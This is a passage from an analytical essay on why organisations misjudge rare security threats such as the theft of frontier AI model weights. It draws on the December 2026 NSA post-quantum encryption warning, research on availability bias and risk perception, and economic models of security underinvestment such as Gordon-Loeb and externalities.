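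Frontier labs may choose their examples in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that its cases are not typical, and that the company picked the most notable and novel activity it had found. This is a sensible way to warn other defenders about new methods, but a reader who took the cases as typical would overestimate how sophisticated most misuse is.

These reports cover advanced attacks by states more than everyday ones, which is evidence against the simplest form of the claim. But a security firm can only report an attack that somebody has detected, and an attack on a prominent victim does not always have large consequences. The study opens with the case of a dissident whose phone had spyware that researchers linked to the Saudi government. The dissident had been in contact with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents later murdered.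 Only 8 of the 629 commercial reports covered the targeted use of commercial spyware.

The selection matters for spending because many policymakers and researchers have few sources other than public reports. Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive that these reports omit a significant part of the activity that could threaten an organisation. A company that based its security budget on them might prepare for a rare technique and neglect its staff's passwords.

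### The encryption warning of December 2026

The clearest and most recent case of attention without a public demonstration is the NSA's December 2, 2026, warning about AI companies' undisclosed discoveries. The agency urged the people who run or supply the US government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the government said the discoveries affected some encryption in use but did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

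The same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported a faster transition. Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not say which systems the discoveries affected. The next day, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to speed up the transition aggressively, starting with their most critical systems.

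On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding the methods. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, committing money and staff time because of an attack that the public has not seen.

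The companies had seen it themselves, though, and reported it to the government. For this small group, the discoveries may be as convincing as the forged certificate was in 2008, but everyone else has to trust them. The warning shows that a public demonstration is unnecessary when organisations with enough authority have private evidence. It doesn't show that they would have acted without evidence.

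The transition they are speeding up began for another reason. NIST has been publishing post-quantum standards since 2024. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google moved its recommended deadline up to 2029 in March 2026. A presidential order in June set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important federal systems and 2035 for the rest. All of this came before the December warning, and Matishak and Martin report that experts say quantum computers are still years from use outside research laboratories.

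Governments and companies have therefore spent years preparing for an attack that no one can yet carry out. One reason is that adversaries can steal encrypted messages now and read them later. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting messages for this purpose. If defenders waited until someone demonstrated the attack, they could protect new messages but not the ones already copied.

Acting on secret evidence also causes problems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the government will not say which encryption is weak, that the experts who could explain are staying quiet, and that panic is an expensive way to carry out major upgrades. Organisations without their own cryptographers can't tell which systems to fix first. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, consulted experts who saw no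 evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. It is too early to know how many businesses will. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare", which suggests that most threats compete for attention without one.

### Who waits for a demonstration?

Academic researchers in AI security seem to follow demonstrations most closely, since a working attack is often enough for a paper. Organisations that would have to pay for a change also tend to wait for one, as RapidSSL did with MD5, though most of its competitors did not. NIST, Google and the NSA have acted earlier. They employ people who can judge a mathematical result themselves, and they can plan over many years. A school with old network software has neither advantage, and may reasonably wait for a browser maker or government agency to tell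 it what to do.

Frontier labs are more like Google than like the school because they have expert staff and private information about their own weaknesses. Anthropic's work in April shows that a lab can act against weight theft before anyone demonstrates it. If the labs' defences still could not stop a state, the lack of a public demonstration is probably only part of the reason.

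## Why do unseen threats feel unlikely?

Most people can't look up how often spies steal secrets from AI companies, so they have to estimate it. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because people come across common things more often and remember them more easily. It goes wrong when examples are easy to recall for another reason, such as fame or recent news. Psychologists call the resulting error availability bias.

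In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman played people a recording of 39 names. Some people heard the names of 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. For others, the sexes were reversed. When 99 listeners were asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Another 86 listeners tried to write down the names, and on average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. In a similar experiment about the letters in English words, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

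A security engineer can probably think of many prompt injections but no confirmed theft of frontier weights by a state. The engineer would be right to conclude that prompt injections are more common, but wrong to conclude that theft is too unlikely to worry about.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when people can't recall examples of an event, they try to imagine how it might happen, and consider it unlikely if no plausible story comes to mind. They also suggested that people in a conflict can imagine their own plans more easily than their opponent's, and so underestimate how much initiative the opponent will take. They did not test either idea, but both would lead defenders to underrate a state attacker whose methods they have never seen.

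### Judged and actual causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, studied how people judge real dangers. They told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, then asked for estimates of the deaths from 40 other causes. These are some of the group's average answers:

| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
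|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |

The group overestimated causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated more common ones. Comparing causes that are about equally common helps show whether drama matters too. Tornadoes and lightning killed similar numbers, but the group thought tornadoes killed more than five times as many people. The group also thought homicide killed over three times as many people as falls, when the real difference was less than 10%.

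Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that newspapers were partly responsible for people's misjudgments of how common different causes of death are. Over 184 days, the local paper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death. In a later experiment, the researchers told participants about such sources of error and asked them to correct for them, but the participants' estimates did not improve.

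Later data give little support to the idea that the news distorts people's sense of risk, though psychologists often cite this study as evidence for it. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original results together with two newer studies from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries, the media exaggerated how common dramatic causes of death were compared with undramatic ones, but only the Americans in the original study made the same error in their estimates. The combined data were about seven times as likely if drama had no effect on people's estimates as if it did.

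The number of cases people knew of among their friends, relatives and acquaintances did predict their estimates in all three studies. Pachur suggests that people may discount news stories when they judge how common something is. If security staff do the same, they may rely more on what has happened to colleagues at other companies than on headlines. They would not learn of a theft that nobody noticed from either source. News coverage could still affect how much security attention a threat gets, since Pachur leaves open whether it changes people's level of concern or governments' priorities.

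### Dread and unfamiliarity

How risky something seems also depends on the kind of harm it does. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) drew on surveys in which experts, students and members of two civic groups rated 30 activities and technologies. Two broad qualities, dread and unfamiliarity, explained much of the difference between the ratings. Dread was highest for risks that seemed uncontrollable, fatal and able to kill many people at once. Unfamiliarity was highest for risks that seemed new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on almost every undesirable characteristic. The students ranked it the riskiest of the 30, while the experts, whose rankings followed expected deaths more closely, ranked it 20th.

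The theft of model weights is unfamiliar and hard to observe, and its worst possible effects are catastrophic. Slovic's findings therefore suggest that people would find it frightening if they thought about it, but availability bias suggests that they seldom will. The experts' approach of judging risk by past deaths doesn't resolve this, because there are no past deaths from weight theft to count.

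### Described and experienced risks

People can learn about a rare event from a description or from experience, and the two can lead to opposite choices. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Israel choices between pairs of options with small payoffs. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw only two buttons. Each click showed one random outcome from that button's option, and the students could click as often as they liked before choosing an option to play for real money.

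Four of the six problems offered a sure amount or a gamble. Each percentage in the table comes from 25 students.

| Sure option | Gamble | Chose the gamble after reading a description | Chose the gamble after clicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 | 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Win 3 | 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |
| Lose 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 72% | 44% |

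The first problem most resembles a security decision. Students chose between a sure loss of 3, which is like the price of a defence, and a 10% chance of losing 32, which has a slightly worse expected loss of 3.2. Most students who read a description of the gamble took the sure loss, but most who learned about it by clicking took the gamble. In all six problems, the students who read descriptions chose as if the rare outcome mattered more than it did for those who clicked.

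One reason is that the students stopped clicking early, typically after about seven clicks on each button. The chance of missing a 10% outcome in seven clicks is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. In the first problem, 12 of the 25 students saw the large loss less often than its true probability implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Only six of the other 13 did. Recent outcomes also influenced choices more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

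Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe an objection by the psychologists Fox and Hadar that people who take small samples usually see too few rare events. On this view, people may choose sensibly given what they have seen, and the error is in the sample rather than in their reasoning.

The largest review of the evidence, which Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig published as *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, supports much of this objection. It combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap between described and experienced choices was 9.7 percentage points, far below the 36 points in the original experiment. The gap was about twice the average when one option was safe and much smaller when both were risky. Small samples were the main cause, but some of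 the gap remained even with almost no sampling error.

If small samples are the main problem, labs could reduce it by sharing records of attacks, so that each learns from more than its own history. But even a long record would leave out the thefts that nobody noticed, whereas the students saw every loss.

### Why terrorism frightens people who live beside volcanoes

People seem to exaggerate some rare dangers and ignore others partly because they learn about some from descriptions and others from experience. Most people know terrorism from news reports and videos that describe attacks in detail, but they know many other dangers mainly from long periods in which nothing happened.

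Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, give the example of Mount Vesuvius. Nearly 800,000 people live in the area at greatest risk, despite scientists' warnings and offers of money to move. The volcano last erupted in 1944, so most of them have been told about the danger but have only experienced living there without an eruption. Hertwig and Wulff report that when description and experience conflict, people often give more weight to experience.

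They use a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession to show how reassuring such experience can be. After *n* quiet days in a row, the rule puts the chance of another at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). For someone who has lived near Vesuvius for 20 years, or about 7,300 days, this is

7,301 ÷ 7,302 ≈ 0.9999.

By the same reasoning, the chance that the next 7,300 days will all be quiet is only

7,301 ÷ 14,601 ≈ 0.5.

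The rule ignores everything geologists know about volcanoes, so the 50% is not a reliable forecast. But it shows that a record that is good evidence about tomorrow can be poor evidence about the next 20 years. A security engineer who finds no sign of theft each morning is in a similar position. Even if the yearly chance of theft were 2%, five years without a theft would be the usual result.

Describing a rare danger to people doesn't always make them take it seriously. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) discusses insurance experiments in which people knew the odds. They were more willing to insure against likely small losses than unlikely large ones, even when the expected losses were the same. One explanation is that people ignore a danger altogether if its probability seems too low.

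Hertwig and Wulff note that people also tend to judge a general danger as more likely when someone lists the specific ways it could happen. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal model weights might therefore alarm a reader more than a single sentence about theft would. The list could correct an estimate that was too low, but it could also push a reasonable one too high.

### How groups spread alarm

People also learn what to fear from one another. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe how a belief can spread because people keep hearing it. People without much information take others' concern as evidence of danger and repeat the claim. Others go along to win approval or avoid criticism. Each repetition makes the danger easier to recall, so more people find it plausible. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an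 availability cascade and people who try to start one availability entrepreneurs.

One of their main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built near buried chemical waste. They argue that public alarm there in the late 1970s went well beyond the evidence of harm to health. Critics can reply that residents had good reason to demand action before scientists had finished studying the danger.

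A working jailbreak is well suited to such a cascade because people can easily copy it and show it to others. The first few people who repeat it provide useful evidence that it works. Hundreds of later posts make it more familiar but provide little evidence of whether criminals use it or how much harm it does.

Social pressure can also keep people quiet. An employee who warns of a theft that no one can prove risks looking foolish, so people may say nothing, and their colleagues may take the silence as a sign that nobody is worried. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) explains why risks that experts consider minor can cause great public concern, and argues that social and institutional processes can either strengthen or weaken people's sense of a danger.

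Strong emotion can make people give little weight to probability. Sunstein calls this probability neglect, and in a 2002 article of that name he discusses an experiment in which Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. For the less emotional prospect of losing $20, the typical answer rose from $1 to $18. A board horrified by the idea of weight theft might react the same way to a yearly chance of 0.02% as to one of 2%, although the expected loss at 2% would be 100 times as large.

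The security writer Bruce Schneier applied this research to security in *The Psychology of Security* (2008), arguing that people can feel safer or less safe than they are. He has often criticised what he calls movie-plot threats, specific and frightening scenarios that lead governments to guard against one plot while neglecting others. For example, after a passenger tried to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb in 2001, US airports began making travellers take off their shoes.

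Schneier's usual complaint that spectacular threats get too much attention is compatible with the worry about weight theft. The shoe bomb became a famous story because the attempt failed in front of witnesses, whereas a theft that nobody notices gives people no story to tell.

### Catastrophes without precedent

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the law professor Jonathan Wiener argues that people neglect some catastrophes because they have never happened. He calls this the unavailability heuristic. Societies often learn to manage common problems, such as overfishing, by living through the damage and then changing their rules. With a rare global catastrophe, they may have no earlier case to learn from, and the first one may destroy them or leave them too damaged to use the lesson. Wiener adds that people can become numb to mass suffering, so their concern does not grow in proportion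 to the number of victims.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge writes in its summary of the argument, *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, that this inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty is. Many ordinary risks are uncertain too, but people can often correct their mistakes about those as they go along.

Yet people sometimes prepare for events without precedent, as the move to post-quantum encryption shows. Tversky and Kahneman thought that a film about an accidental nuclear war could make viewers believe such a war was more likely. A lack of precedent may therefore matter less when experts have worked out how an event would happen, or when fiction has made it easy to picture.

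### Do security professionals make the same errors?

Most of these experiments involved students or members of the public, and some had tiny stakes. The largest possible loss in the button experiment was worth 64 cents. Security teams have more at stake and more time, and they can consult written records and intelligence reports. Slovic's surveys also give some reason to expect better judgement from experts, at least about dangers with a known death toll.

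Professional experience can mislead too. Hertwig and Wulff consider a doctor who gives a vaccine that causes a seizure in about 2 of every 10,000 children. The doctor would have to vaccinate 3,466 children to have an even chance of seeing one such seizure. A doctor who relied on experience alone could easily underrate the risk, even after years of practice. A security chief has far fewer chances to learn about state theft because they have worked at only a handful of companies.

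In *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (2019), Jalali, Siegel and Madnick had experienced professionals and a group without that experience play a simulation game in which they decided when to invest in a company's defences. Over 1,479 runs, both groups made similar errors in dealing with the uncertainty of attacks, but the professionals were better at learning, through repeated play, to invest before an attack came. They can't practise this way for catastrophic theft in their real jobs, because nobody can live through it many times.

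Some organisations wait until they have suffered a breach to invest in security. Kwon and Johnson's *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014) found that, among US healthcare organisations, investments made before a security failure were associated with fewer later failures than investments made in response to one. This suggests that waiting is harmful, but not that availability bias causes organisations to wait. A hospital may know about a danger but not find the money to address it until a breach forces it to.

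Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 only partly fits the psychology. It looked for accidents in its own tests only after OpenAI disclosed one, as we would expect if a vivid example made the danger easier to imagine. But there had been no public theft to prompt its security effort in April.

Evidence from other fields suggests that the effect of a disaster on people's behavior fades. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study in which young drivers drove more carefully for at least two months after a severe crash. In the third month their risky driving increased, although it stayed below its earlier level. Another study examined 1,300 settlements hit by major floods. People moved to safer ground afterwards, but by the second generation they were moving back towards the river.

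If people at frontier labs respond in the same way, they will tend to ignore weight theft as long as it goes unnoticed, even if it is fairly likely. A detailed account of a theft, with a named culprit and a frightening use of the stolen model, could make them overrate the danger. They might then spend heavily on preventing that particular kind of theft and relax after a few months without an incident, even though a more careful thief could have gone undetected during that time.

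Availability bias may lead firms to neglect silent theft, but a firm that would bear little of the harm might do so even with an accurate view of the risk. To help separate these explanations, researchers could give two groups of executives the same probabilities and costs, and give one group a vivid story as well. If the story made that group willing to spend more, their choices would depend on more than the firm's financial interests.

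## Why do firms underspend on rare, shared losses?

British banks once spent more on security than American banks, yet lost more to cash-machine fraud. In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson blamed the rules for disputed withdrawals. When an American customer denied making a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless until fraud became widespread.

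Anderson and Moore conclude in *The Economics of Information Security* that a system is especially likely to fail when the people guarding it are not the ones who suffer if it fails. Even if the British banks judged the risk of fraud correctly, they had little reason to prevent it as long as customers paid for most of it.

### Harm that falls on other people

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people who didn't make it. Anderson gives an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which attackers take over thousands of home computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. A computer's owner might happily pay $100 for software that protects the computer, but probably wouldn't pay even $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon. Anderson and Moore compare this to air pollution. In 2018 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious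 Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* that such externalities may lead private firms to underinvest in security even when they act rationally.

The theft of model weights could have a very large externality. If a state used a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients would bear most of the harm. The lab would still have the model, though it might lose customers and some of its lead over competitors.

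A court could order the lab to pay for the harm, but the lab can pay no more than it has. Limited liability also protects its shareholders, who can lose only what they invested. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how people and firms behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability just like one that creates a $30,000 liability, so they may take too little care or do something too dangerous to do at all. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

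Such a firm also has less reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000 loss, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell found that such firms underspend less on care when the law excuses anyone who took proper care. Taking proper care then removes the whole liability instead of just making an accident less likely, so it can be worthwhile even for a firm that could not pay for all the harm.

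The damage from an attack can far exceed what the maker of the compromised software could pay, as NotPetya showed in 2017. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) describes how Russian military hackers spread destructive software through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program made by a small family business. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

Investors value the largest frontier labs at much more than $50 billion, so if a model theft caused $50 billion of harm, the lab's ability to pay might matter less than whether the victims could win in court. The victims might have to prove that the attackers used the stolen model, that the attack would have failed without it, and that the lab had been careless. For a smaller lab or a worse catastrophe, the lab's ability to pay would matter too.

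### How much a rational firm would spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. They assumed that each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before. To minimize the total of its spending and its remaining expected loss, the firm should keep spending until another dollar would reduce that loss by exactly one dollar.

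To calculate that amount, Gordon and Loeb needed a formula for how the chance of a breach falls as spending rises. They tried two families of formulas. In one, every dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. If the firm's expected loss without extra spending is *E*, and *k* measures how well the spending works, then spending *z* gives a total cost of

*z* + *E*e^(−*kz*).

The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

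1 − *kE*e^(−*kz*) = 0, so *z* = ln(*kE*) ÷ *k*.

As a share of the expected loss, the best amount to spend is therefore

*z* ÷ *E* = ln(*kE*) ÷ (*kE*).

This share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when *kE* equals e (about 2.718). If *kE* is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save at most a dollar.

Gordon and Loeb found the same ceiling for their other family of formulas, in which the chance of a breach falls more slowly as spending grows. The best amount to spend is at most 25% of the expected loss for the slowest-falling formulas in that family, and this maximum approaches 37% as the formulas fall faster.

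In the invented example of two threats, weight theft had a 2% chance each year and would do $50 billion of harm. Suppose the lab would bear $2 billion of that. Its expected loss is $40 million a year, so it should spend at most about $14.7 million. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year, so its ceiling is about $368 million.

These are only ceilings, and the best amount depends on how well the defences work. The next table uses the formula above and assumes that the chance of theft halves each time a firm adds a fixed sum to its yearly spending.

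| Yearly cost of each halving | Best spending for the lab | Best spending for society |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $14.7 million | $61 million |
| $100 million | $0 | $279 million |
| $1 billion | $0 | $0 |

If halving the chance of theft costs $10 million, the lab's best choice leaves a 0.72% yearly chance of theft and an expected harm to society of about $361 million a year. Spending another $46 million would cut that harm to about $14 million, but the lab would receive only a small part of the benefit. If a halving costs $100 million, the lab's best choice is to spend nothing, even though society would gain from spending $279 million. This case may be more realistic, since protection against states is likely to be expensive. If a halving costs $1 billion, the money would do more good elsewhere, even though a theft would be terrible.

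Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for catastrophic losses or national assets. They assumed the firm is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same expected loss, which is unrealistic when the gamble could end in disaster. A cautious society would spend more than the amounts in the table. They also assumed that attackers do not change their methods in response to new defences, and that a firm can improve its security a little at a time. However, a lab that wants to isolate its systems from outside networks may have to spend a large sum before it gets any benefit.

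### Is 37% really the limit?

Mathematicians later showed that the 37% ceiling holds for many more formulas, though not all. In *Coordination in Network Security Games*, Lelarge (2012) imagined a firm choosing from a list of independent defences, each of which stops some fraction of attacks. Two defences that each stop half would together let through a quarter. If the firm buys the best-value defences first, each further dollar removes no larger a fraction of the remaining risk than the last. Lelarge proved that under this condition, called log-convexity, the best amount to spend is never more than 37% of the expected loss. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Baryshnikov proved this independently, and both of Gordon and Loeb's families of formulas meet the condition.

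Other formulas justify spending above the 37% ceiling. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed some that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions but make it worthwhile to spend up to 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing a technical requirement about smoothness raised this to almost 100%. The construction starts from threats that enough money can eliminate. For example, if every dollar reduced the chance of theft equally and $39 million brought it to zero, the lab should spend all $39 million to avoid an expected loss of $40 million. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later article about the model, accepts that the 37% rule doesn't always hold.

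The argument about externalities doesn't depend on the 37% rule, because it never makes sense for a firm to spend more than its whole expected loss. In the example, that limit is $40 million a year for the lab and $1 billion for society. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) added other people's losses to the model in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. They found that these losses raise the socially best investment by at most 37% of their expected value, or about $353 million in the example.

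### Rewards for work that managers can count

So far this section has treated the firm as a single decision-maker, but its staff have their own interests. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied employees who divide their time between several tasks, some easier to measure than others, in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. If an employer pays a bonus for results on the measurable tasks, employees will spend less time on the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity. The employer may do better to pay a fixed salary, even though this weakens the incentive to do the measurable work.

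A security engineer can close 30 known software flaws in a month and show a manager the list. If the engineer instead spends the month checking whether a spy could copy a model's weights, there may be no results to show. When promotions depend on the number of flaws closed, the engineer has good reason to work on the flaws, even if both the engineer and the manager think spies are the greater danger.

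Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving hard-to-measure tasks and easily measured tasks to different people. A lab could have a separate team to defend against state attackers and not judge it by the number of flaws it fixes. Labs publish little about how they reward their security staff, so outsiders can't tell how much this problem affects labs.

Senior managers may also leave before a rare loss happens. If the yearly chance of theft is 2%, a security chief who stays for four years has a 92% chance of seeing no theft in that time. A chief who cut spending on that threat would probably look efficient, and a successor would have to deal with any later theft. Anderson writes that managers also often protect themselves by buying products they know to be inferior from well-known suppliers, because this makes them less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong.

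### Security that buyers cannot see

Customers could reward good security by paying more for it, but they usually can't recognise it. Anderson explains this with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Suppose half the cars are good and worth $3,000, half are bad and worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain, and the price falls to $1,000.

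Software buyers can see new features and compare prices, but they have little reason to trust a vendor's promises about security. Vendors therefore gain little from security improvements that buyers can't see. Anderson sums up the attitude of vendors who release insecure products early as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Releasing early can be rational in markets where the most popular product tends to attract even more users.

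Outside evaluations could help buyers if the evaluators were independent. Under an earlier American scheme, the government itself evaluated the products it would rely on. A later European scheme had vendors pay for evaluations, and an international scheme copied it. Anderson argues that this encouraged vendors to look for the most lenient evaluator.

A company may refuse to buy an AI assistant that falls for published prompt injections, but it can't compare how well labs protect their weights. Even a customer who could might not pay extra for better protection, because stolen weights would mostly harm other people, whereas a hijacked assistant could expose the customer's own email. Better information would therefore improve defenses against prompt injection more than defenses against weight theft.

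### Measures that no observation can rule out

Security staff who ask for money face another difficulty. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that a break-in shows that a system is insecure, but people can never observe that a system is secure. A system that nobody has broken into may still be insecure.

It follows that no observation can show a security measure to be unnecessary. That would require finding a secure system that lacks the measure, and nobody can know that a system is secure. Herley used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online shop for 15 years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim that such passwords are unsafe. When new attacks appear, organisations have reasons to add measures, but they never observe a reason to drop one. Herley concludes that organisations have no systematic way to rank measures by importance.

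A finance director may be told that every security measure is essential and have no way to test that, which weakens every request for money. A demonstrated attack gives one request an advantage because it proves that the existing defences are not enough. Someone asking for protection against spies may have only assumptions about what the spies can do. A finance director who pays to fix a demonstrated flaw may therefore be following the best evidence available.

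Herley notes that a prediction becomes testable once it has a time limit. This helps with frequent attacks. A company can give half of its users stronger log-in checks and count how many accounts in each half attackers hijack that year. It helps much less with weight theft. If five labs each had a 2% yearly chance of theft, there would be about a 60% chance (0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60) that none of them lost its weights in five years. Even if the labs noticed every theft, five years without one would be weak evidence about which defences worked.

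### Why past losses are a poor guide

The usual alternative to such arguments is to look at what past attacks have cost. Losses from computer attacks are often heavy-tailed, which means a few enormous cases make up a large part of the total. Averages therefore work less well for these losses than for quantities such as people's heights, where no single person can change the average of a large group by much.

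Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, studied how many people's personal details each data breach exposed. Among large breaches, the chance that a breach affected more than *x* people fell roughly in proportion to *x*^(−0.7). Since 10^0.7 is about 5, breaches ten times as large were about five times as rare. Each tenfold increase in size therefore added about twice as much as the previous one to the total number of people affected.

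If this pattern held for breaches of any size, breaches would have no finite average size. Each tenfold increase in the number of cases collected would typically make the measured average about 2.7 times as large. In reality the world's population limits the size of a breach, but the average would still depend mostly on a few giant breaches that a short record might not include.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) reached a less extreme conclusion in *Hype and Heavy Tails*. They found that the sizes of American data breaches over about ten years fitted a log-normal distribution, which has a finite average but still produces occasional extreme values. They also found that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent during that time, despite widespread alarm. A few huge breaches can occur close together by chance, so a bad year can mislead people as much as a quiet one.

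More recent financial figures show a similar gap between ordinary and extreme losses. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 put most of the directly reported losses from cyber incidents at around $0.5 million each. It estimated that extreme losses had more than quadrupled since 2017, to $2.5 billion, or about 5,000 times the size of an ordinary loss.

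These studies cover losses that firms discovered and reported, and they mostly measure exposed records or costs to the firms themselves, so we can't use them to estimate how likely weight theft is or how much harm it would do. But they show that a firm that sets its budget from the average of a few ordinary years can underestimate its future losses, even from common kinds of attack.

Recent attacks can still be useful evidence. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to attacks that come in clusters. If one attack makes another more likely soon afterwards, a firm has good reason to spend more just after an attack, though an outsider might mistake this for availability bias.

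### What the lab itself would lose

The example assumed that a lab would bear only $2 billion of the harm from weight theft. A lab's weights are among its most valuable assets, so its real stake could be much larger, and a large enough stake could remove much of the underspending. If the lab would bear $20 billion, its best spending would rise to $48 million when each halving costs $10 million, not far below the $61 million that would be best for society. When each halving costs $100 million, the lab's best spending would rise from nothing to $147 million, about half of what would be best for society.

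How much the lab would lose depends on who steals the weights. A rival company could use them to win the lab's customers. If an intelligence service used the model in secret, the lab might lose very little while others suffered great harm, so the lab may have the least incentive to prevent the thefts that would harm the public most.

Anthropic says its protections are meant to stop corporate spies and criminals, but not state programmes that single out the company. This fits the pattern, but the reason may simply be that states are much harder to stop.

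Anthropic's transfer of about 150 engineers to security and related work in April 2026 is harder to explain if the company itself has little to lose. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year, which is only a guess, the work costs $75 million a year. Under the 37% rule, a firm should spend that much only if its expected loss is at least $204 million a year, about five times the $40 million in the example. The comparison is rough because some of the work protects against threats other than weight theft. Anthropic may also care about harm to other people. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider the public interest as well as profit.

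Security can delay a lab's work as well as cost it money. Suppose stricter controls delayed a new model by two weeks a year, and each week of delay cost the lab $20 million in sales. The delay alone would cost $40 million, as much as the lab's whole expected loss from theft in the original example. A lab that bore only $2 billion of the harm would reject the controls even if they worked perfectly.

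Society might lose much less from the delay than the lab would, because if customers bought a rival's model instead, much of the lab's lost revenue would go to the rival. Competition can therefore make security look more expensive to a lab than it is to society, in addition to the externality that makes its benefits look too small. Neuberger's view that the labs' budgets don't match their own warnings is consistent with this, though the labs could also have misjudged the risk.

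One lab's spending may also do little good if other labs have similar models. Anderson and Moore compare this kind of problem to a medieval city in which each family guards one stretch of the wall. In a siege, the city is only as safe as the stretch guarded by the laziest and most cowardly family. If any of three labs' weights would suit a state equally well, it can choose the easiest target. When one lab improves its defences, the thieves may turn to a competitor, which protects that lab but not the public. A legal duty on all the labs could protect the public better, and no lab would fall behind the others by complying.

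## How do vulnerability lists and scores direct effort?

An engineer who has to fix 30 software flaws this month must choose them from many thousands of published ones. Most security teams use public lists and scores to help them choose, so these influence where much of security attention goes. But the lists cover only flaws in products, and the best-known score mainly measures damage to computer systems. A frontier lab's worst loss might begin with a bribed employee and mostly harm people outside the company.

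### One flaw, from discovery to the KEV list

Companies use Splunk Enterprise to search their computers' logs. Recast Software's *June 2026 Third Party Vulnerabilities and Patches* (2026) describes a flaw in the program that lets an attacker create or truncate files without logging in.

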